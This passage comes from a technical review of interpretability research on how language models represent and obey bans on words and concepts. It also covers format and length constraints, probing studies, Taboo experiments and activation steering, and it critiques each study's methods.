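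In the other 73% of failures, the ban did not make the word more likely. Most failures in this study are therefore better described as insufficient suppression, at least in their net effect. Priming could still occur in many of them if the ban partly cancels it.

The two versions differ on these points:

| | First version | Corrected version | What the earlier result distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
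| Failure rate in the outer bins | 9% and 46% | 5% and 44% | It made bans look less reliable, especially at low pressure |
| Suppression in successes and failures | 0.228 and 0.052, all pressures together | 0.90 and 0.19, at pressures of 0.8 or above | It mixed the strength of the ban with the initial probability of the word |
| Late layers | Changes in probability | Changes in raw logits | It exaggerated the MLPs' push in failures |
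| Patching | Effect reverses at layer 23 | Effect begins at layers 18 to 20 | It placed the cause of failure in the last few layers |
| Signs of priming | Failures only | Failures and successes | It made a pattern common to both look like the cause of failure |

One of the first version's examples of "override" was also arithmetically impossible, because a suppression of 0.92 and a remaining probability of 0.82 would require a pressure of 1.74.

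Based on the 87.5% figure, the first version advised against naming the forbidden word and suggested wording such as "Do not mention any cities". The corrected base rates remove most of the support for that advice, and Rana had not tested the alternatives.

Evidence from longer answers suggests that naming a forbidden word usually helps a model avoid it. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models in Italian on Taboo, a game in which the player describes a word without using a list of forbidden ones. The test used 194 cards from a physical edition. Gemma-3-4b-it avoided every forbidden word and its relatives in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt left out the list, and in 91.2% when the prompt included it. For gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning turned off, the figure rose from 24.7% to 72.2%.

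With reasoning turned on, gpt-oss-20b complied 97.4% of the time, and its few violations were all words related to the forbidden ones, not the forbidden words themselves. A model that can work through the rules before answering may catch a word it would otherwise have used. Qwen cannot do this in Rana's one-word format.

Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the words in Gemma without naming them. They found an SAE feature for each word and steered the model away from those features. This produced 55.7% compliance, which is better than no intervention but much worse than listing the words. Steering isn't equivalent to a carefully phrased instruction, so this result doesn't rule out the advice to avoid naming banned words. But if priming were usually stronger than the ban, listing the words would have lowered compliance, and it raised compliance in both models.

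### The "white bear" study

People who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect known as ironic rebound. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tests whether forbidding a word can backfire in the same way in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B.

Their dataset, ReboundBench, contains about 5,000 prompts built from templates. Each prompt introduces a topic, forbids a word and adds up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. One example asks for a text about farm animals, forbids "sheep" and then adds a sentence about raising cows and pigs for food. The distractors are of three types:

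- Semantic distractors are about the topic but leave out the forbidden word.
- Syntactic distractors are grammatical filler with little content.
- Repetition distractors restate the surrounding text without naming the word.

One study measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next. It reports that rebound, in which the prohibition makes the word more likely, appears immediately after the instruction and is strongest with semantic distractors and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little rebound or even the reverse.

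Their measure of rebound is

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{forbidden} \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

where $\ell$ is the relative length of the distractor, from 0 to 1, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average log-probability of the forbidden word in the prompts with the longest distractors ($\ell \geq 0.95$). Those prompts also contain the ban. Mann and colleagues assume that the instruction has lost most of its force by then, so that the word has returned to its natural probability.

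This baseline can't show that a ban backfires. Suppose a word's natural probability is 5%, and the ban lowers it to 1.6% immediately after the instruction and 0.1% after a long distractor. The measured rebound would be 4 bits, because the first probability is 16 times the second, even though the ban made the word less likely at both points.

The measure would also detect rebound if the model ignored the words "do not". A recently mentioned word tends to be more likely than one mentioned a thousand tokens earlier, so "Please mention sheep" could produce much the same decline. Consistent with this, the effect fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths in all but one combination of model and distractor. By definition, it also averages zero across the longest distractors. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that rebound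 intensifies with longer distractors, and the abstract of a later version omits it.

Rana's first version compared each banned prompt with the same prompt without the ban. Mann and colleagues' white-bear study defines a similar score, using matched prompts that leave out the instruction, but reports no values for it. Neither score can separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it. Showing priming would require comparisons with prompts that leave the word out and with prompts that mention it without forbidding it, and the white-bear study reports neither. Rana also omitted the base rate among successes. That problem doesn't arise in the same form in the white-bear study, which doesn't classify answers as successes or failures because it records next-token probabilities rather than whether the model goes on to use the word.

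Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, Pythia and OPT, also have no training in following instructions, so they treat "do not mention sheep" as ordinary text about sheep. The exceptional result for GPT-OSS-20B might reflect its ability to follow the instruction, though the researchers suggest its synthetic training data or its architecture instead.

To look for a mechanism, Mann and colleagues disabled each attention head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in turn and measured the effect on the forbidden word. The heads that suppressed the word most were around layers 8 to 13, and the heads that amplified it most were in layers 12 to 17. The largest effects were about 4 logits. The researchers report that 15 to 20 heads typically account for at least 80% of the rebound, and that these middle-layer heads partly undo the suppression from earlier layers.

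These heads may well amplify the word, but the experiment doesn't connect them to the prohibition. Models contain heads that copy repeated words and heads that suppress them even when the prompt forbids nothing. Dahiya and Blondin studied sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names, and should continue with the other. They found that the main suppressing head in each of three trained Pythia models gives between 34% and 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name. Disabling such a copying or suppressing head would change the score of "sheep" after both "do not mention sheep" and "please mention sheep". Only a difference between these two changes would show that the head responds to the ban.

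*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* compares prompts that forbid a concept with prompts that merely mention it. In Llama-3.1-8B, total attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower when the concept was forbidden, although some middle-layer heads attended to them more. Attention alone doesn't show whether those heads amplify or suppress the concept, but the lower total doesn't support the idea that a ban draws extra attention to it.

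### Attention heads in Llama-2, MLPs in Qwen

In Llama-2, 28 of the 35 components that suppress the forbidden word are attention heads. In Qwen, the MLPs stand out for promoting the word. The two models may work differently, but the studies' methods alone could produce this contrast.

Counting components makes the heads in Llama-2 look more dominant than they are. *Forbidden Facts* treats each head as a separate component but each layer's MLP as a single one, so there are 32 times as many heads as MLPs. The 35 components include 2.7% of the heads and 22% of the MLPs, which means an MLP was eight times as likely as a head to be included. Comparing the total effect of all the heads with that of all the MLPs would be fairer than counting them.

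The choice of control also favours attention heads over MLPs in Llama-2. The paired prompts differ only in which word they forbid, and that information can reach the last position only through attention. Comparing the prompts largely cancels any support the MLPs give the natural answer regardless of the ban, whereas Rana's measure of the total push on the word includes that support.

The tasks differ too. *Forbidden Facts* mostly examines strong suppression of facts the model knows. Rana's prompts include idioms and surreal sentences, with pressures from near 0 to near 1, and much of the analysis concerns failures. Researchers studying how suppression works will tend to find the components that lower the forbidden word's probability, while those studying why it fails will tend to notice whatever keeps that probability high.

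The effects of single components are also hard to compare. When irrelevant words in the prompt had led Llama-2 to suppress "California", restoring just the top suppressor head raised the word's probability from 17.7% to 37.3%. No single layer's attention output had as large an effect in Qwen. But the researchers had designed the "California" prompt to activate such heads, and its starting probability was in the middle of the range, where a given push changes the probability a lot. Many of Qwen's prompts are near 0 or 1, where the same push would barely change it.

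The results are compatible with MLPs supporting the natural answer in both models while attention conveys the instruction to avoid it. Some MLPs may then help suppress that answer, much as later MLPs complete the process that attention begins in Zhou and colleagues' account of negation. Researchers could test whether Qwen differs from Llama-2 by repeating the Llama-2 experiment on it, with a ban on an unrelated word as the control. They could measure the effects in log-odds, separately for prompts where the ban succeeds and prompts where it fails.

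## Whether a forbidden concept remains represented

When a model obeys a ban, its answer doesn't contain the forbidden word, but the concept may still be present in its activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati, in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, give the example of a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. It is easy to confuse three claims about such a model:

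1. A probe can decode the concept from the model's activations.
2. The concept is more active than it would be if the prompt had never mentioned it.
3. The concept influences what the model writes.

A probe might detect "knife" when a prompt bans mentioning knives in a description of a kitchen, even if the ban didn't make the concept more active. Knives belong in kitchens, so the probe might detect them just as well when the prompt is only "Describe a kitchen". Even if the ban does make "knife" more active, later components might not use the extra activity, in which case the model would write the same description as it would without it.

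The third claim covers two opposite effects. The description might dwell on chopping boards and sliced onions, or it might leave out the worktop altogether. In a weak sense the claim is true whenever a ban works, since a model that would have written "knife" and now doesn't must have used the information that knives are forbidden. The open question is whether the concept affects the rest of the text. (Whether a ban makes the word itself more likely to appear, the rebound that Mann and colleagues tried to measure, is a separate matter.)

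### Probing for the white bear

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested 17 categories of concept, including weapons, self-harm, politics and privacy, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. They put each of 136 contexts into five conditions, which gave 680 prompts:

| Condition | Added to "Describe an arctic environment." |
|---|---|
| Absent | nothing |
| Mention | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Direct ban | "Do not mention white bear." |
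| Indirect ban | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers." |

For each concept, they trained a probe at every layer to distinguish text that evokes the concept ("The white bear walked across the frozen landscape") from similar text that doesn't ("The seal rested beside the frozen shoreline"). The probe gives a score from 0 to 1. Because a probe needs a single vector, they used either the last token's activation or an average, taken over all the tokens or only those associated with the concept. The table gives the scores at the layer where the direct ban differed most from the absent condition.

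| Tokens used | Layer | Absent | Indirect ban | Direct ban | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.604 | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| All tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.664 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| Concept tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.556 | 0.883 | 0.873 |

The forbidden concept is clearly decodable. At the last token, the effect of the ban peaks in the first few layers and then fades, whereas the score in the mention condition stays high through the middle and later layers. With the other two methods, the effect of the ban lasts through most of the network.

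A strong white bear effect would mean that the concept scores higher when forbidden than when merely mentioned. This is true in all three rows of the table, but those rows cover early layers, chosen because the ban's effect peaked there. In the concept tokens, the concept scores 0.02 to 0.07 higher when mentioned than when forbidden at every reported layer from layer 8 onwards. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their results don't consistently support the strong effect. The concept usually scores highest when mentioned, somewhat lower when forbidden, and far lower than either when absent.

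Word order may explain the exception at the last token. In the example prompts, the ban ends with "white bear", whereas the mention ends with "in the description". At layer 3, little information may have moved more than a word or two, which would also explain why the mention scores no higher than a prompt that doesn't name the concept. Rewording the mention so that it also ends with "white bear" would test this.

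### Does the probe just read the word?

The banned prompt contains the words "white bear" and the absent prompt doesn't, so a probe could score them differently without detecting anything about the ban. The scores at layer 0 suggest that this difference in wording accounts for most of the gap. Layer 0 is the raw token embeddings, before any attention head or MLP has acted. In the concept tokens, the ban and the mention both score 0.802 at that layer and the absent condition scores 0.219, so the gap is already 0.583. It is again 0.583 at layer 28, and at the layers reported in between it ranges from 0.569 to 0.810, with the peak at layer 4.

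The indirect ban is meant to answer this objection by never naming the concept, and it does show that the probe responds to more than the concept's name. But "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" still refers to a white bear, in words that a white-bear probe might well have learned to recognise. When Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the indirect test on other models, the effect in Mistral-7B was largest at layer 0, where it can only come from the individual words. In Llama it was largest at layer 1. In Gemma-7B-IT it peaked at the last layer, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain that result.

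All three models scored highest when the concept was mentioned, lower when it was indirectly banned, and lowest when it was absent. However, the mention and the indirect ban differ both in whether they forbid the concept and in whether they name it. The comparison lacks an indirect mention, such as "Include a large white mammal living in arctic regions", which would differ from the indirect ban only in the instruction.

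The unrelated ban controls for the possibility that any prohibition raises the score. It neither forbids nor mentions the concept, so it can't separate the effects of the two, and the tables of probe scores omit it. The most useful comparison is therefore between the direct ban and the mention, which both contain the word. The ban scores slightly lower than the mention in most layers. The study gives good evidence for the first claim about persistence, but it supports the second only in the sense that a prompt containing a concept activates that concept more than a prompt without it.

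### "Think about X" and "don't think about X"

A stronger design measures the concept's representation while the model writes text that doesn't contain the forbidden word. Lindsey, at Anthropic, used this design with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study first presented in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025). Lindsey asked the model to write a given sentence and, while writing, either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. The sentence is the same in both cases, so differences in wording can't explain differences in the activations.

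To find a direction for each word $c$, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about $c$" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

$$v_c = h_c - \bar{h}$$

The measure is the cosine similarity between $v_c$ and the activations on the tokens of the written sentence. Directions for unrelated words provide a baseline.

In every Claude model tested, the word's representation was more active under "think" than under "don't think". In most models, it was also above baseline under "don't think". The gap typically appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. In the Claude 3 models, the representation was still above baseline in the final layer, where it could affect the output, but in Claude Opus 4.1 it had fallen back to baseline by then.

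The gap depends on what the model is asked to do, not just on whether the word is in a positive or negative phrase. Promising a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening a punishment, produced much the same gap as the direct instructions. Statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller gap or none.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found the same ordering in an open model, Gemma-3-27B, which accepts images as well as text. The model wrote a fixed sentence about a picture while the prompt told it either to imagine an object or not to think about it. In layers 37 to 61 of the model's 62, the object's representation was more active under the instruction to imagine it than under the instruction not to think about it for 95% to 99% of 150 concepts, compared with 35% to 59% for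 an unrelated object.

These results show that an instruction can change how active a concept is, but not that "don't think" activates it more than mentioning it would. Lindsey proposes a possible mechanism but doesn't test it. Some attention heads may attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, which would carry "aquariums" forward whatever the prompt says about it. The instruction might then mark the word as more or less worth attending to.

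The most informative comparison is in a later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. Before reading an intermediate vector, this method multiplies it by a matrix that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would, on average, change the final vectors at the same position and later ones:

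$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts. The top words in the resulting list are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the method would be the ordinary logit lens.

The Anthropic researchers had Claude models copy unrelated text while instructed to think about something, instructed to ignore it, or given neither instruction. They then counted how often the target ranked first in the lens at any layer and position. It almost never did without an instruction. It sometimes did when the model was told to ignore it, but far less often than when the model was told to think about it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to people who are told not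 to think about a white bear.

The study also reports that merely mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. An instruction to ignore the concept can therefore leave it much less active than a mention alone would. The second claim is true in these models if the comparison is with never mentioning the concept, and the mention is enough to explain the difference. "Don't think about X" suppressed the concept less than "ignore" did.

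The lens captures only part of what the activations contain. When the researchers split concept directions like Lindsey's into a part the lens can read and a remainder, the readable part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. A probe may therefore still be able to decode a concept that does not appear in the lens's output.

### Effects on what the model writes

The evidence for the third claim is weaker. Ramnauth and Scassellati first measured attention to the concept's tokens as a sign that the model was still using the concept. In the main text, they report average attention of 0.001 when the concept was banned and 0.012 when it was mentioned, with a difference of −0.002. These figures are inconsistent, and 0.001 is probably a misprint for about 0.010, since 0.012 minus 0.002 is 0.010 and an appendix table gives a mean of 0.0104 for the ban in a second comparison. If so, a ban lowers attention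 to the concept by about 16%, rather than by more than 90%.

Among the heads that attended more to the concept when it was banned, head 4 in layer 14 showed the largest increase. It also stood out when the ban was compared with an unrelated ban, but that comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. Its p-value was 0.006, and in a model with 1,024 heads, several should have p-values that low by chance.

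They then tested for leakage, where text stays close in meaning to a forbidden concept without naming it. For each condition, they measured how similar the outputs were to the concept and how often the outputs named it.

| Condition | Similarity to the concept | Outputs naming it | Outputs analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.275 | 10.0% | 408 |
| Mention | 0.395 | 48.3% | 408 |
| Direct ban | 0.284 | 0% | 375 |
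| Indirect ban | 0.282 | 0% | 380 |
| Unrelated ban | 0.299 | 12.3% | 408 |

In matched comparisons, outputs under the direct ban were 0.012 more similar to the concept than those in the absent condition. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as leakage, but outputs under the unrelated ban were another 0.012 more similar. The text thus appears to be closer to white bears when the prompt forbids flowers than when it forbids white bears, which suggests that the increase comes from having any prohibition in the prompt.

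Both comparisons are unreliable because the study excluded outputs that named the concept from the two conditions that forbid it, but kept them in the others. If the outputs that name the concept score just 0.1 higher than the rest, removing them from the unrelated-ban condition would erase its lead over the direct ban. Removing them from the absent condition would strengthen the evidence for leakage. A fair test would apply the same filter to every condition. The effect is also small, about a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept.

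The exclusion also explains the 0% in the table. It removed 33 of the 408 outputs produced under the direct ban, and if all 33 named the concept, the ban failed 8% of the time. The model named the concept in only 10% of outputs without a ban, so the ban would have made little difference. The model also included the concept in fewer than half of the outputs when told to, so it may not have followed either instruction very reliably.

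The study by Candussio and colleagues of the word game Taboo approaches the question from the other direction. The forbidden words are closely related to the target word that others have to guess, so if forbidden concepts leaked into the descriptions, the clues should remain easy to guess. Besides listing the forbidden words in the prompt and steering Gemma-3-4b-it away from their SAE features, the researchers prevented the models from producing the words. They did this in two ways:

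- Before generation, they set the score of every token that might begin or continue a forbidden word to minus infinity. This can go badly wrong. One card forbids the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian for "for" and "the", and the method blocked 2,171 tokens as a result.
- During generation, they checked each completed word. If it was forbidden, they went back to its first token, blocked that token at that position and let the model continue.

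To measure the quality of the clues, they had a second copy of Gemma read each description and recorded how often the target's first token was among its ten most likely guesses. These are the results for descriptions written by Gemma:

| Method | Descriptions that keep the rules | Exact forbidden word used | Target in top ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 52.1% | 24.7% |
| Words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
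| Tokens blocked beforehand | 98.5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Words blocked during generation | 96.4% | 0% | 17.0% |
| SAE steering | 55.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% |

Listing the forbidden words in the prompt made the target word hardest to guess from the clues. Blocking them in the output produced better clues and fewer violations. Human guessers also did better with blocking than with prompting, with 23% correct for prompting, 31% for steering and 38% for blocking. These percentages combine both models and come from only about 64, 29 and 63 descriptions, respectively. When gpt-oss-20b wrote without reasoning, blocking also led it to give away the target word in 17.5% of its descriptions, compared with 3.1% under prompting, which would help any guesser. That can't explain Gemma's result, because its descriptions gave away the target 1.5% of the time under both prompting and blocking beforehand.

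Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes too cautious and leaves out useful information. If so, the forbidden concepts affect the rest of the text by pushing the description away from related ideas, whereas leakage would draw it towards them. The study didn't measure activations under the ban, so it can't link the vaguer clues to how strongly the model represented the forbidden concepts.

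The steering result is harder to interpret. Candussio and colleagues argue that steering preserves the associations needed for a good clue, while blocking loses them. But nearly a third of the steered descriptions contain a forbidden word, which gives steering an advantage because those words were chosen for making the answer easy to guess. Comparing only the descriptions that follow the rules would remove this advantage.

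The compliance figure for steering is also too high. In the sample given to human guessers, 45% of the steered descriptions switched out of Italian, mostly into English, French or Spanish, and a description in English will rarely contain a forbidden Italian word. Some of the others had nothing to do with the target, such as one that described semolina as a small, hard bump on the skin. Changing these features clearly changes what the model writes, but much of the change looks like general damage to its output.

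The best evidence that a model uses its representation of a forbidden concept comes from a causal test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one example task, the model needed the Jacobian-lens directions in its earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept. To name the concept, it needed the directions in later layers but not the earlier ones. This suggests that the persistent representation helps a model comply rather than merely accompanying compliance, a question Ramnauth and Scassellati had left open. A trace of "knife" in the earlier layers may therefore help the model avoid mentioning knives, rather than indicate that the ban is failing.

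## How individual constraint types are represented

Most of the component-level evidence on constraints is about forbidden words. For requirements such as lowercase letters, JSON or brevity, researchers have usually looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction, and tested it by steering the model along that direction.

### Extracting a direction for an instruction

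Take the instruction "answer in lowercase". Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, used this procedure for such instructions:

1. Collect $N$ queries, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and make a second copy of each with the instruction added.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at a chosen layer. Call the two vectors $h_i$ (without the instruction) and $h_i^{+}$ (with it).
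3. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i\right), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

4. Give the model a new query without the instruction, and add $c\,u$ to the residual stream at that layer, at every token position.

Each query appears once with the instruction and once without, so its own content largely cancels. For format instructions, the strength is

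$$c = \bar{z} - h' \cdot u$$

where $h'$ is the current activation and $\bar{z}$ is the average of $h_i^{+}\cdot u$. If prompts with the lowercase instruction average 12 along $u$ and the new activation is at 3, steering adds 9. Along this one direction, the activation ends up where it would typically be if the prompt had contained the instruction.

Stolfo and colleagues applied this to the instruction-trained versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Mistral 7B, using prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. When the prompt left out a format instruction, a category that includes replying in a given language, the models complied by accident about 10% of the time, for example by rewriting a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt included the instruction, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering,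 and steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four.

Vectors from the instruction-trained Gemma 2 models also improved compliance in the base models, which had no instruction training. In the 2B base model, they worked better than vectors from that model. The later layers of a base model can therefore already turn such a vector into suitably formatted text at least some of the time.

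The 30% average combines very different results. In Phi-3, steering helped a lot with writing in lowercase and highlighting parts of the text, but much less with ending on a particular sentence. The required sentence varies from prompt to prompt, and Stolfo and colleagues suggest that averaging across prompts loses it.

Under the logit lens, the vector for JSON promotes "json" and opening brackets, and the one for German promotes common German words such as "die". But the vector for lowercase promotes "lower" and "lowest", and the one for Urdu promotes "Islam" and "Pakistan". Each vector is the difference between activations with and without the instruction, so it captures everything the instruction adds, including topics associated with its words. These associations do little harm when they push the output towards the desired behaviour.

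### Words to include and words to avoid

Stolfo and colleagues first built vectors for excluding a word in the usual way, from queries with and without a request such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer". These vectors promoted the forbidden word, so adding them made the model more likely to produce it.

A rough decomposition shows why. Let $m_w$ be the change in the activations that comes from mentioning word $w$, $f$ the change from forbidding it, and $r$ the change from requesting it. Then

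$$v_{\text{exclude}} \approx m_w + f, \qquad v_{\text{include}} \approx m_w + r$$

If $m_w$ is larger than $f$, adding $v_{\text{exclude}}$ promotes the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati's probe results for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this: a concept's probe score was usually only slightly lower when the model was told to avoid the concept than when it was told to include it.

Stolfo and colleagues solved this by computing the inclusion vector and subtracting it. In Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the use of unwanted words whether or not the prompt also banned them. In one example, a model was asked for the steps of a procedure without using the word "step". Without steering, it wrote "By following these steps", and with steering, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

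Subtracting $m_w + r$ steers the model away from the word, much like the SAE steering that Candussio and colleagues tried in Taboo. But it uses nothing the model computes from "do not", so its success isn't evidence that prohibitions have their own direction. The difference $v_{\text{exclude}} - v_{\text{include}}$ would be a better candidate, because the mention of the word cancels out. If that difference were similar across many words and also suppressed a new one, it would be a direction for prohibition in general.

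Inclusion is simpler because mentioning a word and asking for it both make the model more likely to use it. Each word needs its own vector, which took only 20 example prompts to compute. Adding the vector made the requested word appear more often, but this could happen even if the vector represented only the word and not the request. Comparing it with a vector computed from prompts that mention the word without asking for it would show how much the request contributes.

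### Five constraints without the instruction

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison of constraints in *RealControlBench*. They tested whether steering alone could make three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters satisfy five constraints. They extracted directions from 100 questions with and without the instruction, then steered the models on 200 other questions without it. An answer counted as a success only if it met the constraint, was coherent and adequately answered the question. A program checked the constraint, and Qwen3-8B judged the rest.

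The table gives success rates for the mean-difference method, essentially the one Stolfo and colleagues used. The last two columns give the range of success rates across the three models, first with no steering and then with the instruction in the prompt instead of steering.

| Constraint | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | No steering | Instruction in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 85% | 80.5% | 89% | 0% | 88.5–97.5% |
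| One sentence | 67% | 28% | 13% | 0% | 86–94% |
| No commas | 29% | 20% | 59% | 0–2.5% | 91–95% |
| End with a question | 9% | 3.5% | 6% | 0–16% | 89–94% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.5–97.5% |

Cai and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each entry using the same 200 questions they used for scoring. With 15 settings to choose from, this probably adds a few points to the middling results, but it can't explain the 80-point gap between lowercase and the endings. Three other ways of finding a direction gave similar results. Steering didn't help Qwen end with a question, which it did 16% of the time without steering and at most 15.5% of the time with any steering method.

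Lowercase is the constraint best suited to steering, because the rule is the same for every token and a lowercase alternative nearly always exists. The best results came from steering about three quarters of the way through each network, where the added vector can affect the choice of the next token fairly directly. The rule against commas also applies to every token, but the model may have to restructure a sentence to follow it. Adding the "no commas" vector did not backfire, although adding a vector for excluding a word did. One likely reason is that the instruction contains the word "commas" rather than the symbol, so it doesn't promote the symbol by mentioning it.

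For the closing sentence, timing is a more plausible explanation than averaging, which Stolfo and colleagues blamed for the failure of their own ending vectors. In *RealControlBench* the sentence is always "Hope this helps!", so averaging shouldn't lose it. But Cai and colleagues record the activations just before the reply begins, before the closing words are needed. When the instruction is in the prompt, attention heads can retrieve those words near the end of the answer. A steered model has no such instruction in its prompt and receives the same added vector at every token.

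If that is right, the steering results are weaker evidence of how a model normally follows the instruction than the lowercase figure might suggest. A model could follow an instruction mainly by attending to it again whenever it becomes relevant. The direction at the end of the prompt would then hold only part of the information, and that part would vary between constraints.

The study also includes a case where steering failed even though the probes were accurate. One of its methods trains a probe on each attention head and steers the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For the "Hope this helps!" instruction, the probes on 650 of Qwen's 1,152 heads classified all 40 validation prompts correctly, yet steering never produced the sentence. The probes only had to distinguish prompts with an extra instruction from prompts without one, which is possible from superficial differences in wording.

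### One feature or several?

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, looked for instructions in SAE features rather than in a single averaged direction. They used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and wrote each instruction in six ways, some in Chinese, German or Japanese, so that the selected features wouldn't depend on one wording. They scored each feature by the share of 800 samples in which it became active only when the prompt contained the instruction. They steered the models by adding the top $k$ features to the residual stream, each at its usual strength.

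For translation into French, steering with a single feature never worked, even when that feature responded to "translate" and to the names of languages. Success stayed near zero with up to about five features, peaked at 15 and then declined. At the peak, about 25% of outputs followed the instruction fully and about 70% followed it at least partly. The partial successes include a garbled output that mixed an English translation with the words "French translation of the sentence is". Steering worked best in the last layer. Moving it one layer earlier cut the share of outputs that at least partly followed the instruction from 64% to 33%, and steering in earlier layers produced repetitive or irrelevant text.

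He and colleagues conclude that no single concept can represent an instruction. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of features, because adding more features also makes the overall intervention stronger. Some features may matter only for how a reply starts. For example, the feature ranked 14th for French promotes "here" and "Below", which seem unrelated to French but are natural openings for a reply that presents a translation.

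Most of the instructions in *SAIF* are translation and summarization tasks, and the only constraint is to include a keyword. A single SAE feature is enough for at least one constraint, writing in lowercase. When Cai and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with one feature at a time, the best feature for lowercase succeeded on 84.5% of questions, nearly as often as the averaged direction. For each of the other four constraints, the best feature succeeded on at most 5%. The number of features needed therefore seems to depend on the instruction, and possibly on how well researchers choose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered models towards topics and found that individual features worked much better when selected with labelled data, though still not as well as prompting.

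### Length and counting

A model can write in lowercase without keeping track of anything, but to stay under 20 words it needs the limit, an estimate of how much it has written and a way to compare the two. It might get the limit from an instruction or infer it from the text. The length at which the model would stop anyway is a separate quantity that is easy to mistake for a limit.

Stolfo and colleagues computed a steering vector for brevity from instructions such as "The answer should be brief" and added it to Phi-3 at different strengths. In one example, a movie plot shrank from 324 words to 81 at a strength of 20, and to 23 words at 40. When the prompt set a maximum length, ranging from one to five sentences, adding the vector at a strength of 20 improved compliance for all five limits. But they used the same vector for every limit, and a shorter answer is more likely to satisfy any maximum.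 The result shows that the model has a direction for short answers in general, but not how it represents a specific limit such as "at most three sentences".

Shortening a model's reasoning can also reduce its accuracy. Cai and colleagues extracted a direction from pairs of long and short solutions to maths problems. Steering with the average difference shortened the reasoning by only 3% in Qwen and 1% in Gemma. In Llama it did so by 19%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. Asking for shorter reasoning in the prompt shortened it by 30% to 42% in the three models and lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

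The most thorough study of length inside a model concerns answers whose length nobody asked for. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain:

$$r_t = T - t$$

Here $t$ is the number of tokens written so far and $T$ is the total length of the answer. They used three instruction-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. These are the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

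| Method | Average error, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Always guess the median | 70.2 |
| Estimate the total before the answer, then count down | 44.0 |
| Probe the activations at every token | 36.6 |

The estimate before the answer begins partly reflects the question. A simple regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median. The activations gain information as the answer proceeds (third row), although the probe didn't clearly beat the countdown in 7 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Long answers are underrepresented because the study left out those that hit the limit of 1,024 tokens. These were rare on GSM8K but made up about a third of Llama's answers on one reasoning dataset.

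The estimate can also rise. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" mid-solution, usually a sign that it was about to reconsider, the predicted number of remaining tokens rose by 73 on average, compared with a fall of about one at comparable positions. The model may have revised its estimate, or the probe may just have learned to associate "Wait" with long answers. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these explanations.

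They also steered Llama along the probe's direction at layer 24. The average GSM8K answer went from 227 tokens to 155 when they pushed one way and to 283 when they pushed the other. They didn't test a random direction of the same size as a control. At layer 8, a push meant to lengthen the answers shortened them, so disturbing the model can change answer length by itself. The researchers also state that they haven't shown that the model uses this direction.

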